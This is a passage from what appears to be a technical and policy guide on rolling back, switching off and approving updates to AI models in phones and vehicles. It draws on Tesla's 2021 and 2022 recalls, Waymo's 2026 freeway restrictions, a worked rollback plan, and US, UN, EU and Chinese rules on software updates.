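A device can roll back fastest if it still has the old version. Many phones and cars have two storage slots for their software. The device runs from slot A while it installs the update in slot B, then restarts from B, keeping the old version in A. Keeping a second copy of a 4 GB model takes another 4 GB on every device. Without that copy, rolling back a million devices would require downloading 4 million GB in total, which would take about nine hours at a terabit per second, even if every device were online.

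After the restart, the new software in slot B runs a health check. It loads the model, tries it on a few stored inputs with known answers, and measures the time and memory used. If the results are good, it marks slot B as healthy. The bootloader, a small program that runs before everything else, counts the attempts to start and returns to slot A after three attempts without a healthy mark. The bootloader needs no instruction from the developer to do this, which matters when a device crashes before it can reach the network, as many computers did in the CrowdStrike outage.

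The health check won't catch bad decisions by a model that runs normally, or a fault that appears only after hours of use.

An off switch should depend as little as possible on the system it switches off. In one common design, the device regularly fetches a small signed file listing the features it may use, and ordinary code reads that file before running the model. The file should have its own server and signing key, so that staff can still use the switch when the update system has failed. Devices should let that key switch features off but never on, so that someone who steals it could disable a feature across the fleet but couldn't reactivate a dangerous one.

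The developer also has to decide what a device should do when its model is switched off. A keyboard still works without suggestions, but a driverless car can't stop steering while moving. It might finish its trip under tighter limits, or pull over and refuse new passengers.

Some devices won't receive the instruction for weeks. Suppose 95% of a million phones connect every day, and each of the others has a 1 in 30 chance of connecting on any given day. After one day, about 48,000 phones still won't have the instruction, and after 30 days about 18,000 won't. To limit use on these phones, the developer can make permission to use a feature expire, for example seven days after the phone last connected. But if the permission server were down for more than a week, every phone would lose the feature, and people with poor connections would lose it often. Expiry suits a writing assistant better than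 a scam detector, because losing the detector leaves people exposed to scams.

A rollback also has to restore parts that work together. The device can keep the old code, thresholds and prompts alongside the old model, but the new version may have changed the user's stored data. For example, a photo app might turn each picture into 512 numbers and compare them with numbers computed from the user's search words. Model 8's numbers have a different meaning from model 7's, so if a phone goes back to model 7 but keeps the picture numbers from model 8, its searches will return almost random pictures.

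Recomputing the numbers for 20,000 photos at 50 milliseconds each takes about 17 minutes. If the phone keeps model 7's numbers until the developer no longer expects to go back, it uses about 41 MB of storage but has to process only the photos taken since the update when it rolls back. For other kinds of data, developers can spread a change of format over two releases. Release 8 reads both formats but still writes the old one, and release 9 starts writing the new one. Devices can then go back from 9 to 8 without losing anything.

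Developers should rehearse all this on real devices before a wide release. The canary group should run the new version for at least a week before the team rolls it back, because a rollback that works after ten minutes may fail once the device has stored a week of new data. The team should record how long it takes to roll back 50%, 90% and 99% of devices. Even on its own servers, OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o. The team should also rehearse at night, to find out whether it can reach the people who must approve a rollback.

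### When the old model is no longer good enough

An old model may work less well after a rollback than it did when it was new, because conditions have changed. Suppose model 7 caught 80% of scam pages at first, but scammers have since learned to avoid it and it now catches 50%. Model 8 catches 75% but blocks too many legitimate pages. To choose between them, the developer needs model 7's current catch rate, not the 80% in its old test report. The developer can measure the current rate with a holdback group or by running model 7 in shadow mode during the rollout.

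The longer a rollback is delayed, the more useful changes it undoes. When Waymo began installing its school-bus hotfix in November 2025, the faulty release was 11 weeks old. Going back to the software from before that release would presumably have undone 11 weeks of other improvements. A hotfix changes less, but engineers have to find the cause of the fault before they can write one.

Sometimes there may be no good version to return to, as with Waymo's construction-zone fault, which could have been in its cars for years.

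### Bad data left behind

A rollback replaces the model on the device, but the data recorded while the faulty model was running remains on the developer's servers. If the developer trains the next model on that data, the fault may return.

Suppose a faulty keyboard model ran for ten days and the next training set covers 90 days, including those ten. If the fleet records the same amount of data each day, about 11% of the records come from the faulty model. Many developers give recent data more weight. If the weight halves with every ten days of age and the faulty period is the most recent, its records carry about half of the total weight in training.

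The developer can find the affected records only if the software version is stored with each one. Dates aren't enough, because some phones keep the faulty model for weeks after the rollback and others upload old records late. Staff can then hold back every record from the faulty version until they have checked it.

Deleting all of those records would waste useful evidence. A camera image of a closed lane is still accurate even if the car then drove into the lane. The developer can keep the image, replace the recorded steering with a better action, and use some of these cases to test later models. Records of what users chose are harder to repair, because nobody knows what the users would have typed without the bad suggestion.

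Federated learning makes the cleanup even harder. Once the server has averaged the model changes from many phones, it can't subtract the harmful ones unless it kept them separately. The developer may have to return to a copy of the shared model saved before the faulty release and repeat the later training rounds. Phones also need to restore earlier copies of any personal add-ons they trained during the faulty period, then retrain them.

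### Tesla's release of October 2021

Tesla used four of the six responses within two days when an update made some cars brake for no reason. The company's own account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which gives times of day but not exact hours:

- **Late Saturday, 23 October.** Tesla sends firmware 2021.36.5.2 to a limited group of drivers with early access to its Full Self-Driving beta.
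- **Sunday morning.** Customers begin to report false collision warnings and automatic emergency braking.
- **Within hours.** Tesla cancels the update on cars that haven't installed it. On affected cars, it disables the warnings and emergency braking, restores the nearest available earlier version, or does both.
- **Sunday evening.** Engineers can now reproduce the fault reliably. They have found the cause and written a corrected release, 2021.36.5.3.
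- **Sunday night.** Teams around the world test the new release and can't make the fault reappear.
- **Monday morning, 25 October.** Tesla starts installing the corrected release and turns the disabled features back on in cars that have it.
- **Tuesday.** Tesla decides to conduct a recall.
- **Friday, 29 October.** Tesla files its report. All but 17 of the 11,704 recalled cars have the corrected release or a later one.

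The cause was a communication fault between two chips, not retrained weights. One of the chips goes into a low-power sleep in Sentry Mode, which watches over a parked car, and in a standby mode for the Summon feature. The update could break the connection between the chips when the car woke up. The neural networks that process video on the sleeping chip then ran less consistently, and the system sometimes calculated negative velocities for other vehicles, which could trigger the false warnings and braking.

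Restoring only the old weights would therefore have left the fault in place, so Tesla had to restore or correct the whole release. A health check straight after installation could easily have missed the fault, because the fault depended on a car going to sleep and waking up in a certain way.

Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and limiting the release to early-access drivers kept the number of affected cars small. The quick response also depended on customers noticing the fault, and sudden braking is much easier to notice than a scam that a detector has missed.

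False braking can cause a car behind to hit the Tesla, but disabling emergency braking also carried a risk, because the Tesla may then hit something it would otherwise have avoided. The choice can be close. For illustration, suppose the 11,704 cars each drive 30 miles a day, or about 350,000 miles in total. If working emergency braking prevents one crash every 3 million miles, turning it off in all the cars for a day would cause about 0.12 crashes on average.

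Suppose that one false braking in 2,000 leads to a crash and that the feature otherwise still works. Turning it off then makes the fleet safer only if false braking happens more often than once every 1,500 miles. At one every 500 miles, leaving the feature on causes about 0.35 crashes a day, and Tesla should turn it off. At one every 5,000 miles, it causes only about 0.035, and turning it off makes the fleet less safe. A full comparison would also have to weight crashes by severity.

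Tesla's report omits the rate of false braking, the number of cars that lost the features, and whether the company told their drivers. Tesla may not have known the rate on Sunday morning. Turning the features off was defensible for a few hours, but restoring an earlier version was better where possible, because it also gave drivers working emergency braking. Once engineers knew the cause, they might instead have disabled Sentry Mode and Summon standby and left the braking on, but by then the corrected release was almost ready.

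### Waymo's withdrawals from freeways

Waymo has repeatedly restricted its cars' use of freeways while it worked on how they handle closed lanes. The table combines Waymo's NHTSA filings with news reports on the November recall.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones | Freeway restrictions until it has improved how cars learn of closures and respond to them |
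| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | New freeway restrictions the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board reviews the problem | Decision to conduct a recall |
| 16–29 June | | New software for all affected cars, with freeway trips starting to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents | A further software update on 6 November |
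| 9 November | Three more incidents | |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways | No driverless passenger trips on freeways anywhere |
| 19 November | | A second closed-lane recall, with the fix unfinished |

A restriction can protect people long before a fix is ready. The May restriction left most of Waymo's service running. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported that trips on surface streets continued. Waymo notified the regulator of the recall on 12 June, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). Its cars had by then been under freeway restrictions for over three weeks.

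Waymo's June remedy improved its cars' ability to recognise construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be inside one. It also gave staff better information about planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one. If the software missed the cones, the lower speed and the remote assistants could still reduce the danger.

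Those measures weren't enough. The 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the November filing quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), but three cars entered coned-off lanes three days later. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) noted that the latest incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

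Sources disagree about when the cars entered the construction zone. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported the DMV's statement that three cars entered on 5 November, which would be before the update. The federal filing dates three entries to 9 November. KQED's report, published on 17 November, also places the incident in the previous week, so the later date seems more likely, which would mean the update did not prevent the incident.

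The June federal recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- or sixth-generation system, according to Rivers. Many cars are probably in both recalls, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

Waymo went further than the ban required, stopping driverless passenger trips on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as in California. It continued freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. California will lift its restrictions only when Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on its remedy at the time of the recall.

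Tesla needed less than two days to correct a fault that its engineers could reproduce at will. Waymo has the much harder task of showing that its cars can handle closures that differ every night. Its cars had eleven incidents in the 40 days to 9 November, or about one every 3.6 days. If incidents were independent and the cars drove as much as before, 11 days without one would give 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. But incidents come in clusters, with seven cars on one day in May and three on one day in November, so two weeks without an incident might mean only that the cars met no confusing closures.

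Counting the lane closures that the cars encounter would be better. If cars wrongly enter one closed lane in every 1,000 they encounter, Waymo needs about 3,000 encounters without an error for 95% confidence that the new software does better. A hundred test cars that each encountered two closures a night would need 15 nights. The safety driver would take over before the car entered the lane, and each takeover would count as a failure. Repeated passes through the same roadworks would add little evidence, so the test should cover many sites.

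### A worked rollback plan

Suppose a developer has sent model 8, a new scam detector, to a million phones that still have a copy of model 7. Under model 7, about 5% of warnings were on honest pages. Before the release, the team agreed on this plan:

| Action | Trigger | Who may act | Target time | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt installation | At least 33 wrong warnings in an audit of 400, or one major bank or hospital site blocked | The engineer on call, alone | 10 minutes | The server records no new installations |
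| Replace full-page blocks with a small warning | A second audit confirms the problem, or a major site is still blocked | The engineer on call, alone | 1 hour for phones that are online | Phones report that blocking is off |
| Restore model 7 | Model 7 does clearly better on the same pages, and engineers have no tested fix within 4 hours | The release manager and the safety lead, together | 24 hours for 90% of active phones, 7 days for 99% | Phones report the right version, and a new audit rules out an error rate above 8% |
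| Resume updates | A new candidate passes every test, including the pages that model 8 got wrong | A review group outside the release team | No deadline | A new staged rollout |

If model 8 is no worse than model 7, an audit of 400 warnings will find about 20 wrong ones, and the chance of finding 33 or more is below 1%. The team can act on the blocked hospital without a statistical test. After the rollback, the team can audit another 400 warnings to confirm recovery. If 20 are wrong, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 7%, and the rollback passes. If 30 are wrong, the limit is nearly 10%, and the team has to keep investigating.

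A single engineer can halt the update because an unnecessary halt does little damage. Restarting it is riskier, so people who didn't build the model make that decision. Waymo divides decisions in a similar way. Its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the day after the May incidents, and its Safety Board later decided on the recall.

If the error rate stays high after model 7 returns, model 8 probably wasn't the main cause. A popular website builder may have changed its templates, for example, so that both models now flag legitimate pages as scams. To help find out, the team can keep model 8 running in shadow mode on a few thousand phones and compare the two models on the same pages.

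A phone that has been switched off for a month will still have model 8 when someone turns it on. The plan therefore requires phones to fetch the off-switch file before the detector blocks its first page. If a phone can't reach the server, it shows only the small warning until it can. The team also keeps all records made under model 8, including those uploaded after the rollback, out of training until staff have checked their labels.

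## Approving updates and reporting faults under the law

A rollback plan names the people who may withdraw an update. The developer must also decide who may release one, and in many countries regulators have some authority over releases.

### Who approves a release

The team that trained a candidate model usually proposes its release, because it knows the model best. Someone outside the team should be able to veto the release. At a carmaker, this could be a safety lead who reports to a different executive and whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date.

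A manager facing a deadline has a reason to skip worthwhile testing. Suppose two more weeks of testing would cost $300,000 and would catch a fault that has a 2% chance of existing and would cost $50 million. The testing would avoid an average loss of $1 million, which is more than it costs. But 98% of the time it would find no fault, and the manager would have missed the deadline without any visible benefit.

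A reviewer who is blamed only for accidents may block good updates, including safety fixes. Reviewers should therefore give a written reason for each veto and state what evidence would lead them to lift it. A senior executive who overrules a veto should also do so in writing.

Sanghi (2026), in *Staged rollouts become safety evidence*, recommends deciding in advance who can start a release, what evidence they need and which conditions force a pause. Sanghi, who works on perception software for industrial vehicles, also suggests logging each decision to expand or stop, with the measurements behind it. In one example, a model gives correct answers but runs so close to the processor's limit that some cars' systems restart at random. To catch this, the release conditions should cover processing time and restarts as well as accuracy. The article is based on experience and gives no data on how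 much these practices reduce failures.

Each release needs a record that somebody who wasn't involved can follow:

| Part | Contents | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, dates, recording software and anything removed | Whether bad or missing data could have caused a fault |
| Model | Hashes of the weights, with the thresholds, prompts and code released with them | Whether a device was running this version |
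| Tests | Results for each slice, and pass marks set beforehand | Whether anyone tested the situation that went wrong |
| Known regressions | Cases that got worse, how badly, and who accepted them | Whether the company knew of the danger |
| Rollout and rollback | Groups, stopping rules and the last rehearsal | Whether the company could have acted sooner |
| Decisions | Who approved or objected, when and why | When the company knew |

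Retraining almost always causes some negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, so an empty list of known regressions mostly suggests that nobody checked for them. Companies may still want to keep the list short, since an injured person's lawyer could use it against them.

### What triggers a legal review

Some laws require a check before devices install an update, and others apply only once something has gone wrong.

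| Rules | Trigger | Timing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recalls | A safety defect, whatever its cause | Usually after release | In force |
| UN Regulation 156 | A change that affects an approved vehicle feature | Before release | In force, with a revised version adopted |
| US change plans for medical devices | A significant change outside the agreed plan | Before release | In force |
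| EU AI Act | A substantial modification of a high-risk system | Before release | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | After release | Reporting duties in force, most others from December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A claim by an injured person | After release | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
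| China's vehicle rules | An over-the-air update | Before release | In force |

### Recalls in the United States

US carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need permission to send an update. The main legal check comes later, if a safety defect appears. The manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about the defect, as NHTSA (2021) reminded Tesla in a letter.

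In late September 2021, Tesla sent its cars an update to help them detect emergency vehicles' lights in the dark, without filing a recall notice. NHTSA was already investigating Teslas that had crashed into stopped emergency vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021) quotes the agency's position that a manufacturer must file a recall notice when an over-the-air update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. Fixing the defect quickly doesn't remove this duty, because it depends on the danger in the old software.

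A recall can begin after every affected car has been updated. Waymo decided on its school-bus recall 15 days after the last affected car received the hotfix, according to its report to NHTSA. Such a recall still creates a public record of the fault and lets the regulator ask later whether the fix worked, as NHTSA did with its recall query in November 2026.

The words "should have known" make the developer's records important. Suppose an engineer reports on 1 March that a model misses cyclists at dusk, and a committee agrees on 22 March that this is a safety defect. The company may count its five days from 22 March, while the regulator may argue for a much earlier date.

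This system depends heavily on the manufacturer's judgement. Every retrained driving model corrects some of the previous model's mistakes, and treating each correction as a recall would make the serious ones hard to pick out. But a manufacturer can also describe the repair of a dangerous fault as a routine improvement, and outsiders may never find out.

### Tesla's rolling stops

An update can work exactly as its designers intended and still be a defect. In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some cars roll through junctions where every driver has to stop. The cars belonged to drivers with early access to its Full Self-Driving beta. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop:

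- The driver had enabled the feature.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

Tesla's "rolling stop" feature remained available for 15 months. Tesla met NHTSA to discuss it on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided the next day to recall 53,822 cars. It planned to start disabling the feature over the air in early February. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* calls the recall proactive, although the decision followed two meetings with NHTSA. *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla's letter to owners, states that the company had decided a safety defect existed.

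Tesla could point out that human drivers often roll through stop signs, that its seven conditions ruled out the riskiest situations, and that it knew of no collisions or injuries. The lack of known collisions is only modest evidence of safety, because the report doesn't give the number of rolling stops. Two of the conditions also relied on the car's detection. If the car failed to detect a cyclist, it would treat the junction as clear and keep rolling, whereas a full stop would have given both more time.

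Testing the new software against its specification would not have revealed this defect, because the specification allowed the car to roll through. Someone reviewing a release therefore has to ask whether the designed behaviour is right, as well as whether the device follows it. Incomplete stops were a problem again a year later, when Tesla recalled 362,758 cars partly because their driving software might not come to a complete stop at some junctions (Fortune, 2023).

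### UN Regulation 156

The EU, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before its manufacturer can sell it. An over-the-air update can later change features the authority approved. UN Regulation 156 deals with this mainly by requiring authorities to check how the manufacturer manages updates.

The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that the agency, which approves vehicles in the UK, audits the manufacturer's update system and interviews the people involved. Under the original UN regulation (2021), a certificate for the system lasts at most three years, and the authority can check the manufacturer at any time and withdraw the certificate.

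UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the manufacturer to record each update's purpose, the functions the update may affect, which of those functions have type approval, and whether they still meet the rules. The record must also show that the update passed its tests and whether the manufacturer asked for approval. If the update affects an existing approval, the approval authority may have to extend it or grant a new one.

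Approved features can have a software identification number, which changes when an update leads to a new or extended approval. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions each number covers, with hashes or similar checks. Retraining that doesn't affect an approval can change an AI model's weights without changing the number, so the inspector may need the register to find out which version of the model a car has.

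The regulation also requires the car to be able to return to its previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway. This requirement doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly, so the developer needs its own rollback plan for that case.

The closest technical standard is ISO 24089, which covers software update engineering for road vehicles. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* matches the standard's clauses to the regulation's requirements to help manufacturers comply. Sanghi notes that neither text requires a staged rollout, but the records from such a rollout give auditors evidence that the manufacturer can control an update.

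The UN's vehicle forum has adopted a revised version of the regulation, called the 01 series, by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules. In 2026, governments were still arguing over how to apply the regulation. Documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs show that Germany wanted one authority to both certify a manufacturer's update system and approve its vehicles, after enforcement suffered in a case where two authorities split the work. The UK replied that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities.

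In June 2026, the forum also approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative had said that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) and reports from cars in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits models that change often, since a car may be running different weights two months after passing a fixed test.

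### Approving future changes to medical devices

In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A developer who retrains a scan reader several times a year could spend much of that year waiting. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews the planned changes once, together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes its three parts:

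- The description of modifications lists the changes, such as retraining on images from a new scanner.
- The modification protocol explains how the developer will collect data, retrain, test and release the model, with pass marks set in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the developer will reduce the risks.

Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a change consistent with an approved plan needs no supplemental application. The FDA (2025) published the current version of its guidance on these plans in August 2025. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance covers all three main routes to market and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

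Suppose the plan for a scan reader lets the developer release a retrained model if tests show, with 95% confidence, that it finds at least 91% of tumours. A model that finds 376 of 400 tumours has a success rate of 94% and a lower confidence limit of about 92%, so the developer can release it. If it found 94 of 100, the rate would be the same, but the lower limit would be about 89%, and the developer would have to test it on more scans. The FDA says the test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, which helps to expose a model that has memorised one hospital's images.

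Changes made under a plan have to stay within the device's intended use, according to Healthcare Dive, so a reader cleared only for adults would need a new submission before the developer offered it for children. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes in a plan, so a general promise to improve the model wouldn't be enough.

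The law also guards against small losses in performance that add up from one product to the next. Developers can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Under the U.S. Code, they must compare it with the existing device as it was before any changes made under a plan. Otherwise, if five planned updates had lowered a scan reader's accuracy by 2 percentage points, a new product could be cleared by matching the weaker version, and its own updates could then lower accuracy further.

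### EU rules on AI, security and liability

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale, and another after any substantial modification. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

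For some high-risk systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so the planned changes may get no outside review. Under the American scheme, the FDA always reviews the plan. The Act's requirements mostly don't apply directly to type-approved cars, but the EU is supposed to take them into account when it writes vehicle rules.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

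The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most connected products, including phones and many home robots, but not to type-approved cars or medical devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. A backdoor that criminals are using in a scam detector is probably a reportable vulnerability, but the detector's failure to catch an ordinary scam page probably isn't.

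Neither law by itself compensates people injured by an update. The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they first sold the product. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A developer can therefore be liable for releasing a defective model or failing to update an unsafe one.

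Releasing a better model doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older ones stay under the previous rules. The same update could therefore have different legal consequences for two cars sold a few weeks apart.

### China's rules for vehicle updates

In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to register over-the-air updates before sending them, and not to use updates to hide defects. Carmakers must also get approval before changing a vehicle's approved technical characteristics. GB 44496-2024, a mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

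Registration gives the authorities a list of updates to consult when complaints arrive. US regulators don't automatically have such a list. Registration doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has tested the model.

### One pedestrian detector under two sets of rules

Suppose a carmaker retrains the pedestrian detector behind its automatic emergency braking. In night tests, the current model brakes for 90% of pedestrians in dark clothing and the candidate for 96%. False braking rises from once every 20,000 miles to once every 15,000.

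In the United States, the carmaker can install the candidate model without prior approval. It then has to decide whether the old model's performance at night was a safety defect. If so, it must file a recall notice, even if every car already has the new model. If the old model was reasonably safe and the new one is merely better, the carmaker doesn't have to file anything. The new model's extra false braking could later become a separate defect.

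Where UN Regulation 156 applies, the carmaker must first determine whether the update affects an approved feature. An update to automatic emergency braking probably does, because UN Regulation 152 covers that feature in cars. If the old test results no longer describe the car's behaviour, the carmaker may need new tests and an extended approval before release. It must also be able to tell owners what the update changes.

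| | The old model had a safety defect | The old model was reasonably safe |
|---|---|---|
| The update affects an approval | US: recall notice. UN: extended or new approval | US: nothing to file. UN: extended or new approval |
| The update affects no approval | US: recall notice. UN: records only | US: nothing to file. UN: records only |

The American answer depends on how dangerous the old model was, and the UN answer on what the new one changes. A carmaker selling in both markets has to answer both questions for the same weights. (Countries that apply Regulation 156 also have separate rules for recalling dangerous vehicles.)

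Either system could miss the rise in false braking. The US regulator may learn of it only from complaints, and an approval test with a fixed set of scenarios might not trigger an event that occurs once in 15,000 miles. The developer still needs the large-scale testing and staged release described earlier.

### Prior approval and the speed of fixes

Supporters of prior approval argue that a company shouldn't be the only judge of a product that can injure strangers. Tesla's rolling-stop feature, which let cars pass stop signs without fully stopping, supports their argument. It was on the road for 15 months, and Tesla withdrew it only after meeting the regulator. An outside reviewer who read the seven conditions for a rolling stop could have objected before the feature was released.

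Opponents argue that waiting for approval also injures people. Suppose a detector's fault causes two injuries a month and approval takes three months. Six people are injured during the delay, so the review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than six injuries on average. A one in ten chance of catching a fault that would have injured more than 60 people would be enough. Waymo installed its school-bus hotfix within 18 days of deciding to release it, and Tesla corrected its false-braking update in 2021 within two days. A three-month approval would have left both faults in place much longer, unless drivers lost the affected features in the meantime.

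Plans approved in advance are probably the best compromise for routine retraining, because the regulator reviews the method once and the developer can then update the model quickly. The FDA has authorised such plans on all three routes, but that doesn't show whether patients have become safer. A plan also can't anticipate every emergency, so regulators could let developers restrict or switch off a dangerous feature immediately, and require approval only before a substantially different model replaces it.

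### Automatic installation and the owner's consent

The case for installing updates automatically is that other people bear much of the risk when an owner declines one. Pedestrians can't avoid cars whose owners have declined a braking fix. Tesla's remedy for rolling stops worked only on cars whose owners installed the new release. If 5% of owners had not installed it, about 2,700 cars could still have rolled through stop signs.

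Owners can argue that they bought a device with certain features and should have a say before it changes. An update may remove a feature they use, lengthen their car's stopping distance or fail just before a long journey. Some may have had a bad update before and prefer to wait until others have installed the new one.

Regulation 156 gives owners information about updates but no right to refuse them. Before an over-the-air update, the manufacturer must be able to tell owners its purpose, the functions it changes, how long it will take and what they can't use meanwhile. Afterwards, it must be able to tell them whether the update succeeded. For the products it covers, the Cyber Resilience Act requires automatic security updates, where appropriate, to be on by default, with an easy way to opt out and to postpone them. Manufacturers must also deliver security fixes separately from new features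 where technically feasible.

That separation is difficult with a retrained model, because one set of weights may contain both an urgent correction and hundreds of small changes in behaviour, and an owner can't accept one without the others. A developer can automatically install a narrow fix, such as a new operating limit, and offer the retrained model later with a description of what will change. Owners should be freer to refuse an update when the consequences fall mainly on themselves, as with a keyboard or a writing assistant.

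### Public disclosure and commercial secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A full account of what a scam detector misses would help scammers, and test results for every slice could show rivals how to build a similar product. Staff may also write less candidly about known regressions if they expect what they write to be made public.

Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to give the authorities enough information to check compliance, and the authorities must keep trade secrets confidential. Approval material must stay available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. Regulators can therefore examine detailed records that the public never sees. US recall reports are public but contain less information.

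Outsiders need some of these details to protect themselves. Austin's schools and parents, for example, couldn't judge Waymo's school-bus fix without knowing which software version each car was running and how often the cars encountered stopped buses.

The Product Liability Directive gives injured people another way to obtain evidence. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence while protecting its trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But this helps only people who have already been hurt and can afford to sue.

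Without revealing how their models work, developers of safety-critical fleets could publish the date and version of each release, the known regressions that could injure someone, and the number of incidents together with the miles driven or buses encountered. The weights, the training data and the details of any vulnerability that attackers could still use can stay confidential, provided that regulators can inspect them.
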